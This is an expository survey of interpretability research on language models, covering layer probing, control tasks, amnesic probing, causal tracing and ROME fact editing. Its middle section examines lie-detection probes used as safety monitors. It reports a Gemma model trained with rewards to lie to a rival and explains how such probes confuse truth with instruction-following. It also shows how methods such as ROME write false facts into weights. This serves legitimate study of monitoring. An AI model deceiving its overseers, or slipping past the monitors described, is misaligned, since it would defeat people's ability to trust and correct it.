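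Word positions were much more stable. For example, to predict whether the subject was singular or plural, the probe put its weight on the subject noun in nearly every layer. The exception was predicting the depth of the grammatical tree, where the probe put more weight on prepositions at about layer 3 and on nouns at about layer 7. Both are parts of speech, so a single level of the pipeline was spread across different layers. GridLoc relies on the disputed assumption that a large weight indicates importance, but its results agree with those from the simpler probes.

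### What survives

The best-supported part of the label is that surface properties are easiest to read in the lower layers. Probes also show some tendency to need more layers for tasks later in the pipeline. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one. But the multilingual model's mixing weights peaked in earlier layers, so the layer numbers don't carry over even between BERT models.

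De Vries and colleagues also examined part-of-speech tagging in more detail. They trained a separate probe for each layer of both models, 26 in all, and all the probes correctly tagged the same 85% of the test words. On the remaining 1,720 words, the way accuracy changed across layers depended on the part of speech. Accuracy on small, fixed classes of words, such as pronouns, levelled off at about layer 6. Accuracy on verbs kept improving for longer than accuracy on nouns, while adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers. A single peak layer for part-of-speech tagging is an average over these patterns.

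The evidence favours a gradual, overlapping change with depth over separate stages or a boundary with syntax below and meaning above. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a systematic review that recorded in which layers 56 probing studies found syntax easiest to detect, also favours this view.

### A probe can learn the task by itself

These conclusions depend on a probe's accuracy reflecting what the layer contains. But a probe is also a trained model, and with enough examples it can learn much of the task itself. If a layer's vectors merely identify each word, a probe can memorise that "dog" is usually a noun and "eat" a verb. It will then tag most words correctly, even if the layer contains no other information about grammar.

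Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. A control task gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence. All occurrences of "dog" might get tag 17, and all occurrences of "eat" tag 3. These labels have no connection with grammar, so the probe can only predict them by identifying the word and memorising its label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

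selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Hewitt and Liang tested this on ELMo, a language model that is older than BERT and has two layers that process context. The table shows percentages for part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags. The untrained network has random weights in its context layers but uses ELMo's trained word vectors as input.

| Activations | Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
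|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | One hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

On layer 1 of ELMo, the probe with a hidden layer beat the linear probe by only 0.1 points at real tagging, but by 21.6 points at memorising random tags. Its high score on real tagging is therefore weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

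The comparison between layers matters more for the pipeline. Layer 1 looks better for parts of speech when judged by accuracy, and layer 2 barely beats the untrained network on that measure, but layer 2 is clearly ahead on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe uses word identity, which is easier to read from layer 1 because it is closer to the input. The same effect could make parts of speech look "early" in BERT, since 89% of the tags in one of Tenney and colleagues' datasets were already correct at layer 0.

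Selectivity also has problems. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so the control score depends on the activations as well as the probe's abilities. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead measures how compactly one can transmit the correct labels to someone who has the activations, which penalises a probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule.

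### A layer cannot add information about its input

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, raise a deeper objection. Let S be a sentence, T a grammatical property of it, and BERT(S) the vectors that BERT computes from it. Processing can lose information but never create it, a result known as the data-processing inequality:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; BERT(S))

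*I* stands for mutual information, as in the definition of leakage. Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, which is almost certain when the vectors consist of real numbers. One could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so no information is lost and the two sides are equal. The same reasoning applies to each layer, so every layer contains all the grammatical information in the sentence, as the plain text does.

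Layers can change how easy the information is to extract. In the exclusive-or network, the two inputs fully determine the answer, but a linear probe on them can get at most three of the four cases right. A linear probe on the two hidden units gets all four right, even though the hidden layer contains less information than the input. The inputs (0,1) and (1,0) produce the same hidden activations, so they can't be told apart there.

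The inequality applies to all of a sentence's vectors taken together. A single word's vector can still gain information about the word's role, because attention brings in context from other positions. But the first layer can already bring in some information from every other word, so the depth at which a probe succeeds still depends largely on how accessible the information is.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that anyone measuring how much information a layer contains should use the most accurate probe available, however complex. They see no reason to penalise memorisation, and point out that a simple lookup table would solve Hewitt and Liang's control task. Much of this disagreement disappears once the amount of information in a layer is distinguished from how accessible it is. A powerful probe gives the best estimate of the amount, but a claim about layers needs a measure of accessibility,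 and a restricted probe is more useful for that.

They also compared multilingual BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context, in eleven languages. BERT gave a higher estimate for parts of speech in only five of them, but for dependency labels it did so in all eleven, by at most 12%. That figure, from English, understates BERT's contribution. The labels have 4.48 bits of uncertainty, of which 1.00 remains with fastText and 0.45 with BERT. The difference of 0.55 bits is 12% of the total but more than half of what fastText left unexplained.

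For some languages the estimated gain was negative. True mutual information can't be negative, and these estimates came from training the probes on limited data. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) accounts for this limit by defining a measure of information that depends on how much data the probe has. The measure doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, so a layer can make information more available under this measure.

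A remaining difficulty is that scores for different properties have no common scale. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, therefore reversed the direction of probing. They predicted the activations from a list of known features, then left out one group of features and measured how much more of the variation went unexplained:

unexplained variance = squared prediction error / total squared variation

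Leaving out the syntactic features made predictions of BERT's activations worse even when fixed word vectors were still included, so the activations contain grammatical structure that these vectors don't account for. Leaving out the word vectors worsened the predictions more at every layer, though Shen and colleagues caution that the size of the effect also depends on how rich each group of features is.

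### Syntax and meaning in current models

BERT is small and old by current standards. *Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) notes that researchers have largely stopped assigning linguistic functions to layers, because earlier methods couldn't disentangle their results. Some have still repeated this work on newer models.

*Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's inflection, such as past tense or plural, and its lexeme, the base word that "walk" and "walked" share. In English, linear probes identified inflection with an accuracy of about 0.9 or higher at almost every depth, with clearly positive selectivity. Accuracy for the lexeme started at 0.8 to 1.0 and fell in later layers. This suggests that inflection, at least, is not confined to the lower layers.

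Selectivity for the lexeme was close to zero, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the accuracy in early layers reflects surface correlations. But the lexeme task, like the control task, mostly involves matching each word form to a fixed label, so we would expect low selectivity even if the layer represented lexemes well.

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) separated syntax from meaning more directly, mainly in DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model. They collected about 2,000 pairs of sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but different meanings, such as "We must carefully observe the rules" and "We can barely see the stars". They also paired each original sentence with a paraphrase. For both kinds of pair, they measured the extent to which sentences with neighbouring vectors had partners with neighbouring vectors,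 on a scale where 0 means no relation.

When the vectors of the last few tokens were joined, similarity between sentences with the same syntax was above 0.7 at every depth. Similarity between paraphrases was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and fell clearly only at the last layer. The old label is therefore more accurate about meaning than about syntax, because meaning becomes more prominent after the early layers but syntax remains prominent in the upper ones.

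Acevedo and colleagues then tried to remove each component. They averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same parts of speech to get a syntax vector S, and removed that direction from the original sentence's vector X:

X − (X·S / |S|²)·S

For meaning, they did the same with the average over translations into six languages. The table shows the best layer's results on two tests. In one, a linear probe identifies the sequence of parts of speech. The other measures how often the right paraphrase is among the three closest sentences.

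| Removed from each vector | Parts of speech identified | Paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Its meaning component | 0.85 | 0.66 |
| Its syntax component | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Another sentence's meaning component | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Another sentence's syntax component | 0.81 | 0.85 |

The procedure uses each sentence's correct sequence of parts of speech to decide what to remove, which makes the fall to 0.10 less surprising. It is more informative that each removal left the other property readable, although the separation isn't complete. On the neighbour measure, removing syntax noticeably weakened the similarity between paraphrases, while removing meaning largely preserved the similarity in syntax. All the sentences had at most ten words, so these results may not hold for longer and more complicated ones.

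Meaning doesn't always build up steadily across layers. Bogdan (2025), in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, probed two Llama models with short texts of increasing complexity: single objects ("An apple"), pairs that might be related ("A church and organ"), and analogies ("Like a seed and a tree, an egg and a chicken"). Abstraction did seem to rise gradually in the 28-layer model, where properties of single objects were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7, relations in layers 8 to 12, and analogies in layers 10 to 15.

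In the model with 80 layers, relations and analogies peaked twice, in layers 12 to 16 and in layers 25 to 33, with a marked dip between. Bogdan speculates that there may be two hierarchies, one for short stretches of text and one for the wider context, or that the model may update its early representations after processing that context. He attributes the second peak to scale, but the larger model, unlike the smaller one, had also been trained to follow instructions.

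Bogdan's results provide little evidence about whether the lower layers handle syntax. His probes identified past, present and future tense best in layers 3 to 5, and distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical phrases best in layers 3 and 4. But simple and perfect tenses became easier to distinguish up to layer 14 and remained so in later layers. He considered the grammar tests inconclusive.

Probe accuracy can also rise with depth in one model and fall in another of similar size. Bollepally, Muralee and colleagues (2026) probed Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B for the distinction between conventional sentences, such as "the dog is outside", and idioms, such as "bite the bullet". In Llama, accuracy rose through the early layers and peaked at 0.975 in layers 12 to 16. In Gemma, it was highest at the input, at 0.85, and fell almost to chance by the last layer.

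The test used only 40 sentences, so these peaks correspond to 39 and 34 correct answers. Gemma's peak at the input also suggests that the words alone give many of the idioms away, before any layer combines them. Bollepally and colleagues gave the probes only the 15 numbers per layer that contributed most to the overall variation, out of 2,048 in Llama and 1,152 in Gemma. As the probe's accuracy fell in Gemma, the distance between the average idiom and the average conventional sentence grew until layer 25 and collapsed only at the output. Gemma's later layers may therefore still separate idioms from other sentences, but in a form that a linear probe on those 15 numbers can't detect.

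## Truth probes and function vectors: information present against information used

An accurate probe is evidence that information is present in a network's activations, but people often take the probe's label to mean that the network uses that information. The difference matters for safety monitors that use probes to raise an alarm when a language model's activations suggest that it is lying. Developers call the directions behind such probes "truth" or "deception". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information. A network can ignore information that a probe finds easily. Adding a vector to a network's activations can also produce correct answers that standard methods can't find in any of its layers.

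### Deleting what a probe finds

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses the information a probe finds by removing that information and checking whether BERT could still predict words. They first trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech. If the probe depends on one direction, subtracting each activation's component along it makes the probe useless, as when Acevedo and colleagues removed syntax or meaning. A new probe can often find the same property in other directions, so they trained another probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until a linear probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. They then ran the altered activations through the rest of the network.

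The table shows the results for BERT's last layer. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. This score is high because the words were visible in its input. The last column is a control for the damage that any removal of this size would do.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Words predicted after removal | Words predicted after removing random directions |
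|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Parts of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Entity types | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Elazar and colleagues' probes for phrase boundaries in BERT were over 83% accurate, where guessing would give about 59%, yet removing this information didn't hurt word prediction at all. Parts of speech clearly mattered. When they hid the words from BERT and removed information about 12 part-of-speech tags, its accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". The evidence that BERT uses dependency labels is weaker, because removing 738 random directions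 did almost as much damage as removing the label information.

BERT may also have used phrase boundaries before the last layer. When the words were hidden, removing information about phrase boundaries did the most harm in layers 5 to 7, although the loss for phrase starts was small. BERT can also use a property at a different depth from where a probe finds it. When the words were visible, probes could identify the 12 parts of speech with over 80% accuracy at every layer, but removing part-of-speech information did the most harm at layer 11. This is hard to reconcile with a pipeline that handles parts of speech early.

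### Complete and selective removal

Removal is a fair test of use only if it is both complete and selective. It is complete if later layers can't recover the property, and selective if everything else in the activations stays intact. An incomplete removal can make a property look unused when it isn't, and an unselective one can make an unused property look important. (Hewitt and Liang's "selectivity" is a different quantity.)

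Elazar and colleagues' method removes only what linear probes can find, so later layers could still use the property in a nonlinear form. To check whether they had also removed other information, they gave BERT back the correct labels and retrained its word-prediction layer. Accuracy recovered fully for the 12 parts of speech but only to 74% for dependency labels, so removing the dependency labels had probably destroyed other information too.

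Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, measured both requirements with separately trained probes. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", BERT should choose "locks" because "boy" is singular. A good intervention changes the information about "boy" (completeness) without affecting the information about "keys" (selectivity). They scored each from 0 to 1 and combined the scores into a reliability score, as F1 combines precision and recall. An intervention that does nothing is perfectly selective but not at all complete, so its reliability is 0. Every method they tested involved a tradeoff between the two, and none was reliable at every layer. Methods that delete a property were far less reliable than methods that change its value, for instance from singular to plural. Elazar and colleagues used deletion, which is a reason for caution about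 their exact figures.

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models trained on both images and text. They removed the direction that separates text activations from image activations, then gave the models text-only tasks. In Chameleon-7B, accuracy at following navigation instructions fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6, which is good evidence that the model uses the direction selectively. In two other models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, probes could find spatial information in the pathway for understanding images. But removing the corresponding direction there harmed performance broadly, so the result can't show whether spatial reasoning relied on that information in particular.

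### A direction for truth

To find a truth direction, researchers run simple true and false statements through a language model and record the residual stream h at the end of each one. A linear probe trained on these activations gives a direction w, and w·h serves as a truth score. The statements should include negated ones, because otherwise the direction might track whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, which would give the wrong answer for "Paris is not in France".

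Steering along the direction means adding a multiple of it to the activations as the model runs:

h′ = h + α·w

Marks and Tegmark reported that interventions of this kind could make a model treat false statements as true and true statements as false, so a truth direction can influence output. But a direction mixes many features, and the ones that make the probe accurate may not be the ones that influence the answer.

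Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a nine-billion-parameter model from Google. They told the model to answer "True" or "False" incorrectly. Even then, the truth direction at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features and ranked these in two ways. One ranking used the alignment between the probe's direction w and the feature's direction d_i:

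|w·d_i|

The other used the model's sensitivity to the feature's activation f_i, averaged over the statements:

|∂M/∂f_i|, where M = score for "True" − score for "False"

The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features, 7 of their top 50 and 22 of their top 200, an overlap of 11–14%. This is still far above chance, which would give about 2 shared features in the top 200. Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features and counted how often the answer flipped.

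| Features removed | Main test | Average of five repeats | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13–27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The range for shared features covers sets of 16 to 54. The random features are a weak control, because most features in a sparse autoencoder are inactive on any given input and removing them changes little. Comparing shared features with probe-only features is more informative, but the gap between them was under four points on held-out statements.

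The probe's direction is relevant to the answers, since removing all of it flipped 18.1% of them. When 16 features were chosen by their contribution to the probe's score, not just their alignment, 17.6% flipped. The failure is specific to reading a probe's meaning from its weights alone. That method worked for Hinton's family-tree network because each input activated only one unit per group.

Removing the shared features also did not make the model honest. In a test on 800 statements, accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, and 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" while only 4 changed the other way. Part of this imbalance arose because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. In this setting, "pushes the answer towards 'True'" describes the shared features better than "truth" does. The study covers one model, one layer, one autoencoder and one task, so its percentages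 may not apply elsewhere.

### When truth and the expected answer coincide

Tests of how truth probes behave in new situations provide stronger evidence about their labels. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, used a game in which a prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. With an ally, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. With a rival, the two are always opposite, so for any such probe

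AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for the truth

Jayabahu trained a Gemma-2-9B model with rewards until it lied to the rival every time. A truth probe trained on ally conversations then had an average AUC of 0.006 on rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation reached 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide the truth or had stopped representing it. The second probe's success can't come from a linear combination of the prescribed answer and the speaker's role, because the truth is the exclusive-or of those two.

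The mixed training set was also about twice as large, so the improvement may not come only from separating the two labels. Because the prompt states the bit, the probe may be detecting a stored copy of the input. Still, the experiment shows that a "truth" score below chance is poor evidence that information about the truth is missing.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found similar confusions in eight published probes. They had three models answer factual questions both as a normal assistant and as characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the basic test, the false answers always came with a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. They therefore also placed the true and false answers after the same character prompt.

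Another test separated truth from following instructions. For example, the prompt asks for 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to score the correct but misformatted "(13)" above the wrong but properly formatted "[11]". The table shows AUCs (0.5 is chance) for four of the older probes and a new one on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Truth against instructions |
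|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements in a chat | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with instructions to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Seven of the eight older probes scored below chance on the last test, which suggests that they tracked whether the model was following instructions. The eighth scored 0.956 there but 0.196 on the basic test. The new probe's perfect score is less impressive because its training data deliberately set truth against instructions. Its score of 0.976 with the same character prompt is better evidence, since its training data included no characters. But passing these tests doesn't rule out other confusions. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did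 you lie?" probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the study's tests for specific confusions, but only 0.171 with the same character prompt.

Other probes track the format of a task. Tiwari and colleagues cite a 2026 paper in which Sahoo and colleagues found this in highly accurate probes meant to detect a model's mode of reasoning. *Rift* (2026) reports that a deception detector built on Qwen models also worked on Phi-3 and SmolLM2, but that this transfer was partly entangled with prompt structure. "Deception" may be too broad a name for a single direction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) reports that probes trained to detect particular kinds of deception ranked among the top three for their own kind in only 8 of 16 cases. Several kinds were easy for many of the probes to detect, so the probes may partly share a general signal of deceptive intent.

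A probe can still be a useful detector. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), probes for falsehoods outperformed monitors built on language models for two of the three largest models tested. On Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after misbehaviour began than a monitor using Kimi K3. A monitor can work even if the model never uses the information that the probe detects, as long as that information keeps accompanying lies. Calling the direction "truth" implies the broader claim that the score will follow the truth when instructions, roles and formats change, which the scores of most of the older probes failed to do.

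### Function vectors and the logit lens

Function vectors raise the opposite problem. Suppose that a prompt gives several countries with their capitals and then a new country. A language model can infer the task from these examples. To build a function vector, researchers average the activations at the end of prompts with examples and subtract the average for prompts without them:

v = mean(h with examples) − mean(h without examples)

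Adding a multiple of v to the residual stream can make the model perform the task with no examples in the prompt. The same vector works for different countries, so it can't contain the name of each capital. It must change what the later layers do with the country in the prompt.

The logit lens is a simple way to look for an answer before the last layer. It takes the vector at an earlier layer ℓ and applies the model's own output step, a rescaling followed by the final matrix W:

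scores at layer ℓ = W·rescale(h_ℓ)

If "Paris" is among the logit lens's highest-scoring tokens at layer 20, that layer already contains the answer in a form the model's output step can use. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training, so it can't learn the task itself. But it misses an answer that the layer represents in another form.

In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) compared steering with the lens on 12 tasks and six models with seven to nine billion parameters. Steering counted as successful if accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens did if the right token was among its top ten for more than 10% of inputs at some layer. Both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, steering alone in 10, the lens alone in 3, and neither in 1. Nadaf had expected more cases where only the lens succeeded.

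The capitals task on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B shows one of the largest gaps. Adding the vector at layer 4 produced up to 88% accuracy, but the lens never found the capital for more than 5.6% of countries. Applying the lens to the vectors themselves also revealed little. For example, it decoded the past-tense vector, which worked over 90% of the time, into fragments such as "deo" and "aber".

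The 5.6% comes from the model without steering, so these figures don't compare the same runs. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual scores for the next token, so the unsteered model was rarely about to name the capital. Nadaf therefore repeated the reading with steering. On the base Llama model, the lens still found at most 7.8% of the capitals. But on the instruction-trained Mistral model, the lens's success at finding an object's colour rose from 1.2% to 91.8%.

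The scoring may explain part of the remaining gap. A steered answer counted as correct if the right word appeared anywhere in up to five generated tokens, while the lens had to detect the start of that word as the next token. When the task was to name a word's first letter, an answer that merely repeated the word would contain the right letter. The evidence that steering works through information the lens can't detect is therefore weaker than the largest gaps suggest.

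### When a probe finds nothing

Nadaf also trained probes with a hidden layer to predict the answers. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had succeeded, so the information was present in a form the logit lens did not detect. In the other five, no method recovered the answer.

This negative result is hard to interpret because a probe can miss information that is present. On the base Llama model, for example, the best past-tense probe found 5.6% of the answers, while the untrained logit lens found 67.8%. Of the 591 probes that fitted their training data well, 426 (72%) failed on new inputs, with the right answer in their top ten less than 10% of the time. One reason is memorisation. Another is that many tasks have a different answer for almost every input, so a probe may have to produce words that were never correct answers in its training.

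Three of the five unresolved cases involve the colours of objects. The probes scored 82–88% on these, but control probes trained on shuffled answers did at least as well. With only about eight possible colours, a probe can put nearly all of them in its top ten without any information about the object, so the test can't show whether information about the colour is present.

A safety monitor that finds no sign of deception has the same limitation, since the information may be present in a form the monitor can't detect. Steering results don't remove this limitation. If adding a direction makes a model lie, the direction can cause lying, but the model may also lie without any change along it. Calling it a "deception" direction in a monitor requires separate evidence that the model's activations along it change when the model lies without being steered.

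## GPT models: middle layers as the place where facts are stored

A function vector can make a language model name a country's capital without containing the capital, so the fact must come from elsewhere in the network. A common view is that language models store facts in their MLPs, especially those in the middle layers. According to *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026), once the residual stream contains a feature for Michael Jordan, the MLP's weights add associated facts such as "plays basketball". Saying that MLPs store facts is a stronger claim than a truth probe's label, because it is about the weights, which stay the same for every prompt.

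### Keys, values and knowledge neurons

The idea started with a new reading of the MLP's formula. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output, without biases, as a sum over hidden units:

MLP(x) = Σ ReLU(x·k_i)·v_i

Here k_i is the list of weights into hidden unit i, and v_i is the list of weights out of it. Geva and colleagues call k_i a key and v_i a value, because the better the input x matches k_i, the more of v_i the unit adds to the residual stream. These are different from the keys and values in attention. Any MLP of this kind fits the formula, so we can't tell from the formula what the memories contain.

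Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 keys in a 16-layer language model and collected the 25 passages that activated each key most. Graduate students found at least one pattern for every key, such as text ending in "substitutes" in layer 1 and text about TV shows in layer 16. The researchers then turned the value paired with each key into a ranking of next words, much as the logit lens does with activations. In the upper layers, the top-ranked word matched the word that followed the key's top passage in up to 3.5% of cases, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In layers 1 to 10, the match rate was close to zero.

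These memories link kinds of text to likely next words, which is not the same as storing facts. A typical input also activates hundreds of them in each layer, and for at least 68% of inputs, the layer's top word was not the top word of any single memory.

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went further and looked for the hidden units that express a particular fact. They gave the 12-layer BERT prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". If w is a unit's normal activation and P(a) is the probability of the right answer when the unit's activation is a, the unit's score is

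score = w · ∫₀¹ P′(αw) dα = P(w) − P(0)

A unit's score is how much the answer's probability would fall if the unit were off. Dai and colleagues kept units with high scores for most rephrasings of a fact, which gave an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. This number is partly their choice, because they adjusted the threshold until the average was between two and five.

Setting these units to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. The way the units were picked partly explains the drop. A more informative result is that the units responded much more strongly to web passages that mentioned both Ireland and Dublin, for example, than to passages that mentioned only Ireland. Facts about different relations, such as capitals and birthplaces, also shared almost no units. But most of the units were in BERT's top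 layers, not in the middle.

### Causal tracing

The focus on middle layers comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from OpenAI. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of activation patching. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

1. Clean run. Run the prompt and record every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
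2. Corrupted run. Add random noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens before the first layer, so that the model loses track of which building the prompt is about. Record the new probability.
3. Restored run. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activation at one layer and one token with its value from the clean run. Let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Repeat step 3 for every layer and token, and compare how much of the lost probability returns.

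Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, give figures for this prompt. Adding noise to the tokens "The", "Space", "Need" and "le" lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001. They measure the effect of a restoration as a fraction of the loss:

fraction restored = (P_restored − P_corrupted) / (P_clean − P_corrupted)

If a restoration brought "Seattle" back to 0.5, for instance, the fraction would be 0.499/0.922, or 54%.

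Meng and colleagues averaged the results over 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. Noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a loss of 18.6 percentage points when calculated from unrounded figures. The table shows how much of the lost probability returned, with layers numbered from 0.

| What they restored | Token | Layer with the largest effect | Points regained | Share of the loss |
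|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at one layer | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 | 47% |
| MLP outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last of the subject | Around 17 | 6.6 | 35% |
| Attention outputs of ten neighbouring layers | Last of the prompt | Around 32 | 8.0 | 43% |

The effect at the end of the prompt is unsurprising, because the model computes its answer there. The effect at the last token of the subject ("le" in this example) was a new finding. GPT models process text from left to right, so this is the first position where they have the whole name. Some facts didn't follow this pattern. The decisive token was in "Mitsubishi" for the location of Mitsubishi Electric, and it was "Madame" for the place where Madame de Montesson died. In the second case, the model's answer may have been a guess based on the French title.

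Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten MLPs at a time because restoring just one had almost no effect. Their evidence therefore points to a range of layers rather than a specific one.

Meng and colleagues also tested whether the MLPs were needed by restoring the residual stream at one layer for a token in the subject's name, while keeping that token's MLP outputs fixed at their corrupted values. Restorations in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of it. Blocking attention in the same way did not have this effect. This is good evidence for the use claim that the answer depends on something the middle MLPs add at the subject's name. They proposed that these MLPs recall the subject's properties, and that attention in higher layers copies them to the end of the prompt.

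### Writing a false fact into one layer

To test whether the weights store facts, Meng and colleagues built an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). ROME changes only the second weight matrix, W, of one MLP. Let k* be the MLP's hidden activations at the end of the subject's name, averaged over several contexts, and let v* be an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. The edited matrix is

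W′ = W + Λ·(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − W·k*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

C describes how the hidden activations vary together across ordinary text. Multiplying W′ by k* gives W·k* + (v* − W·k*) = v*, so the edited MLP produces the desired output for this subject. For a subject with other hidden activations k, the output changes by Λ times (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk, so the edit affects that subject too unless (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk is zero.

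The table shows results on GPT-2 XL for 7,500 false statements. The first two columns show how often the model gave the new, false answer a higher probability than the true one. The third shows how often it still gave the true answer a higher probability for similar subjects, which the edit should not affect.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Similar subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
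| Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer | 100.0% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

Edits generalised best when made at the last token of the subject and around layer 18, close to the peak in the tracing results. Meng and colleagues took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) notes that later editing methods, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit, also build on the finding about early and middle MLPs.

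### Does tracing find the best layer to edit?

The agreement between tracing and editing was an agreement between averages. Hase and colleagues checked it fact by fact, using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a 28-layer model. They applied ROME at nine different layers and scored each edit by the probability of the new answer:

rewrite score = (P_after − P_before) / (1 − P_before)

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work better at layers with a larger tracing effect for that fact. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Tracing placed many facts outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and MEMIT edit, but edits within that range could still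 change them.

This test was limited because nearly all the edits succeeded. The average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result held for other measures of success and other editing methods, including fine-tuning, where scores varied more. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, a task for which the storage location should matter more. Across all their methods and tasks, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variation than the choice of layer did. One of the clearest links appeared when they trained the model to give the right answer despite noise in the subject, a task designed to resemble tracing.

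### Why restoring and storing are different

Restoring the residual stream at layer 15 brings back everything the earlier layers have added at that token. A large effect shows that enough information has arrived by layer 15 for the later layers to produce the answer. It doesn't show which layer supplied the information, or even that "Seattle" is part of it. The noise hides the identity of the building, so the restored vector might only identify the Space Needle, with later layers retrieving the city.

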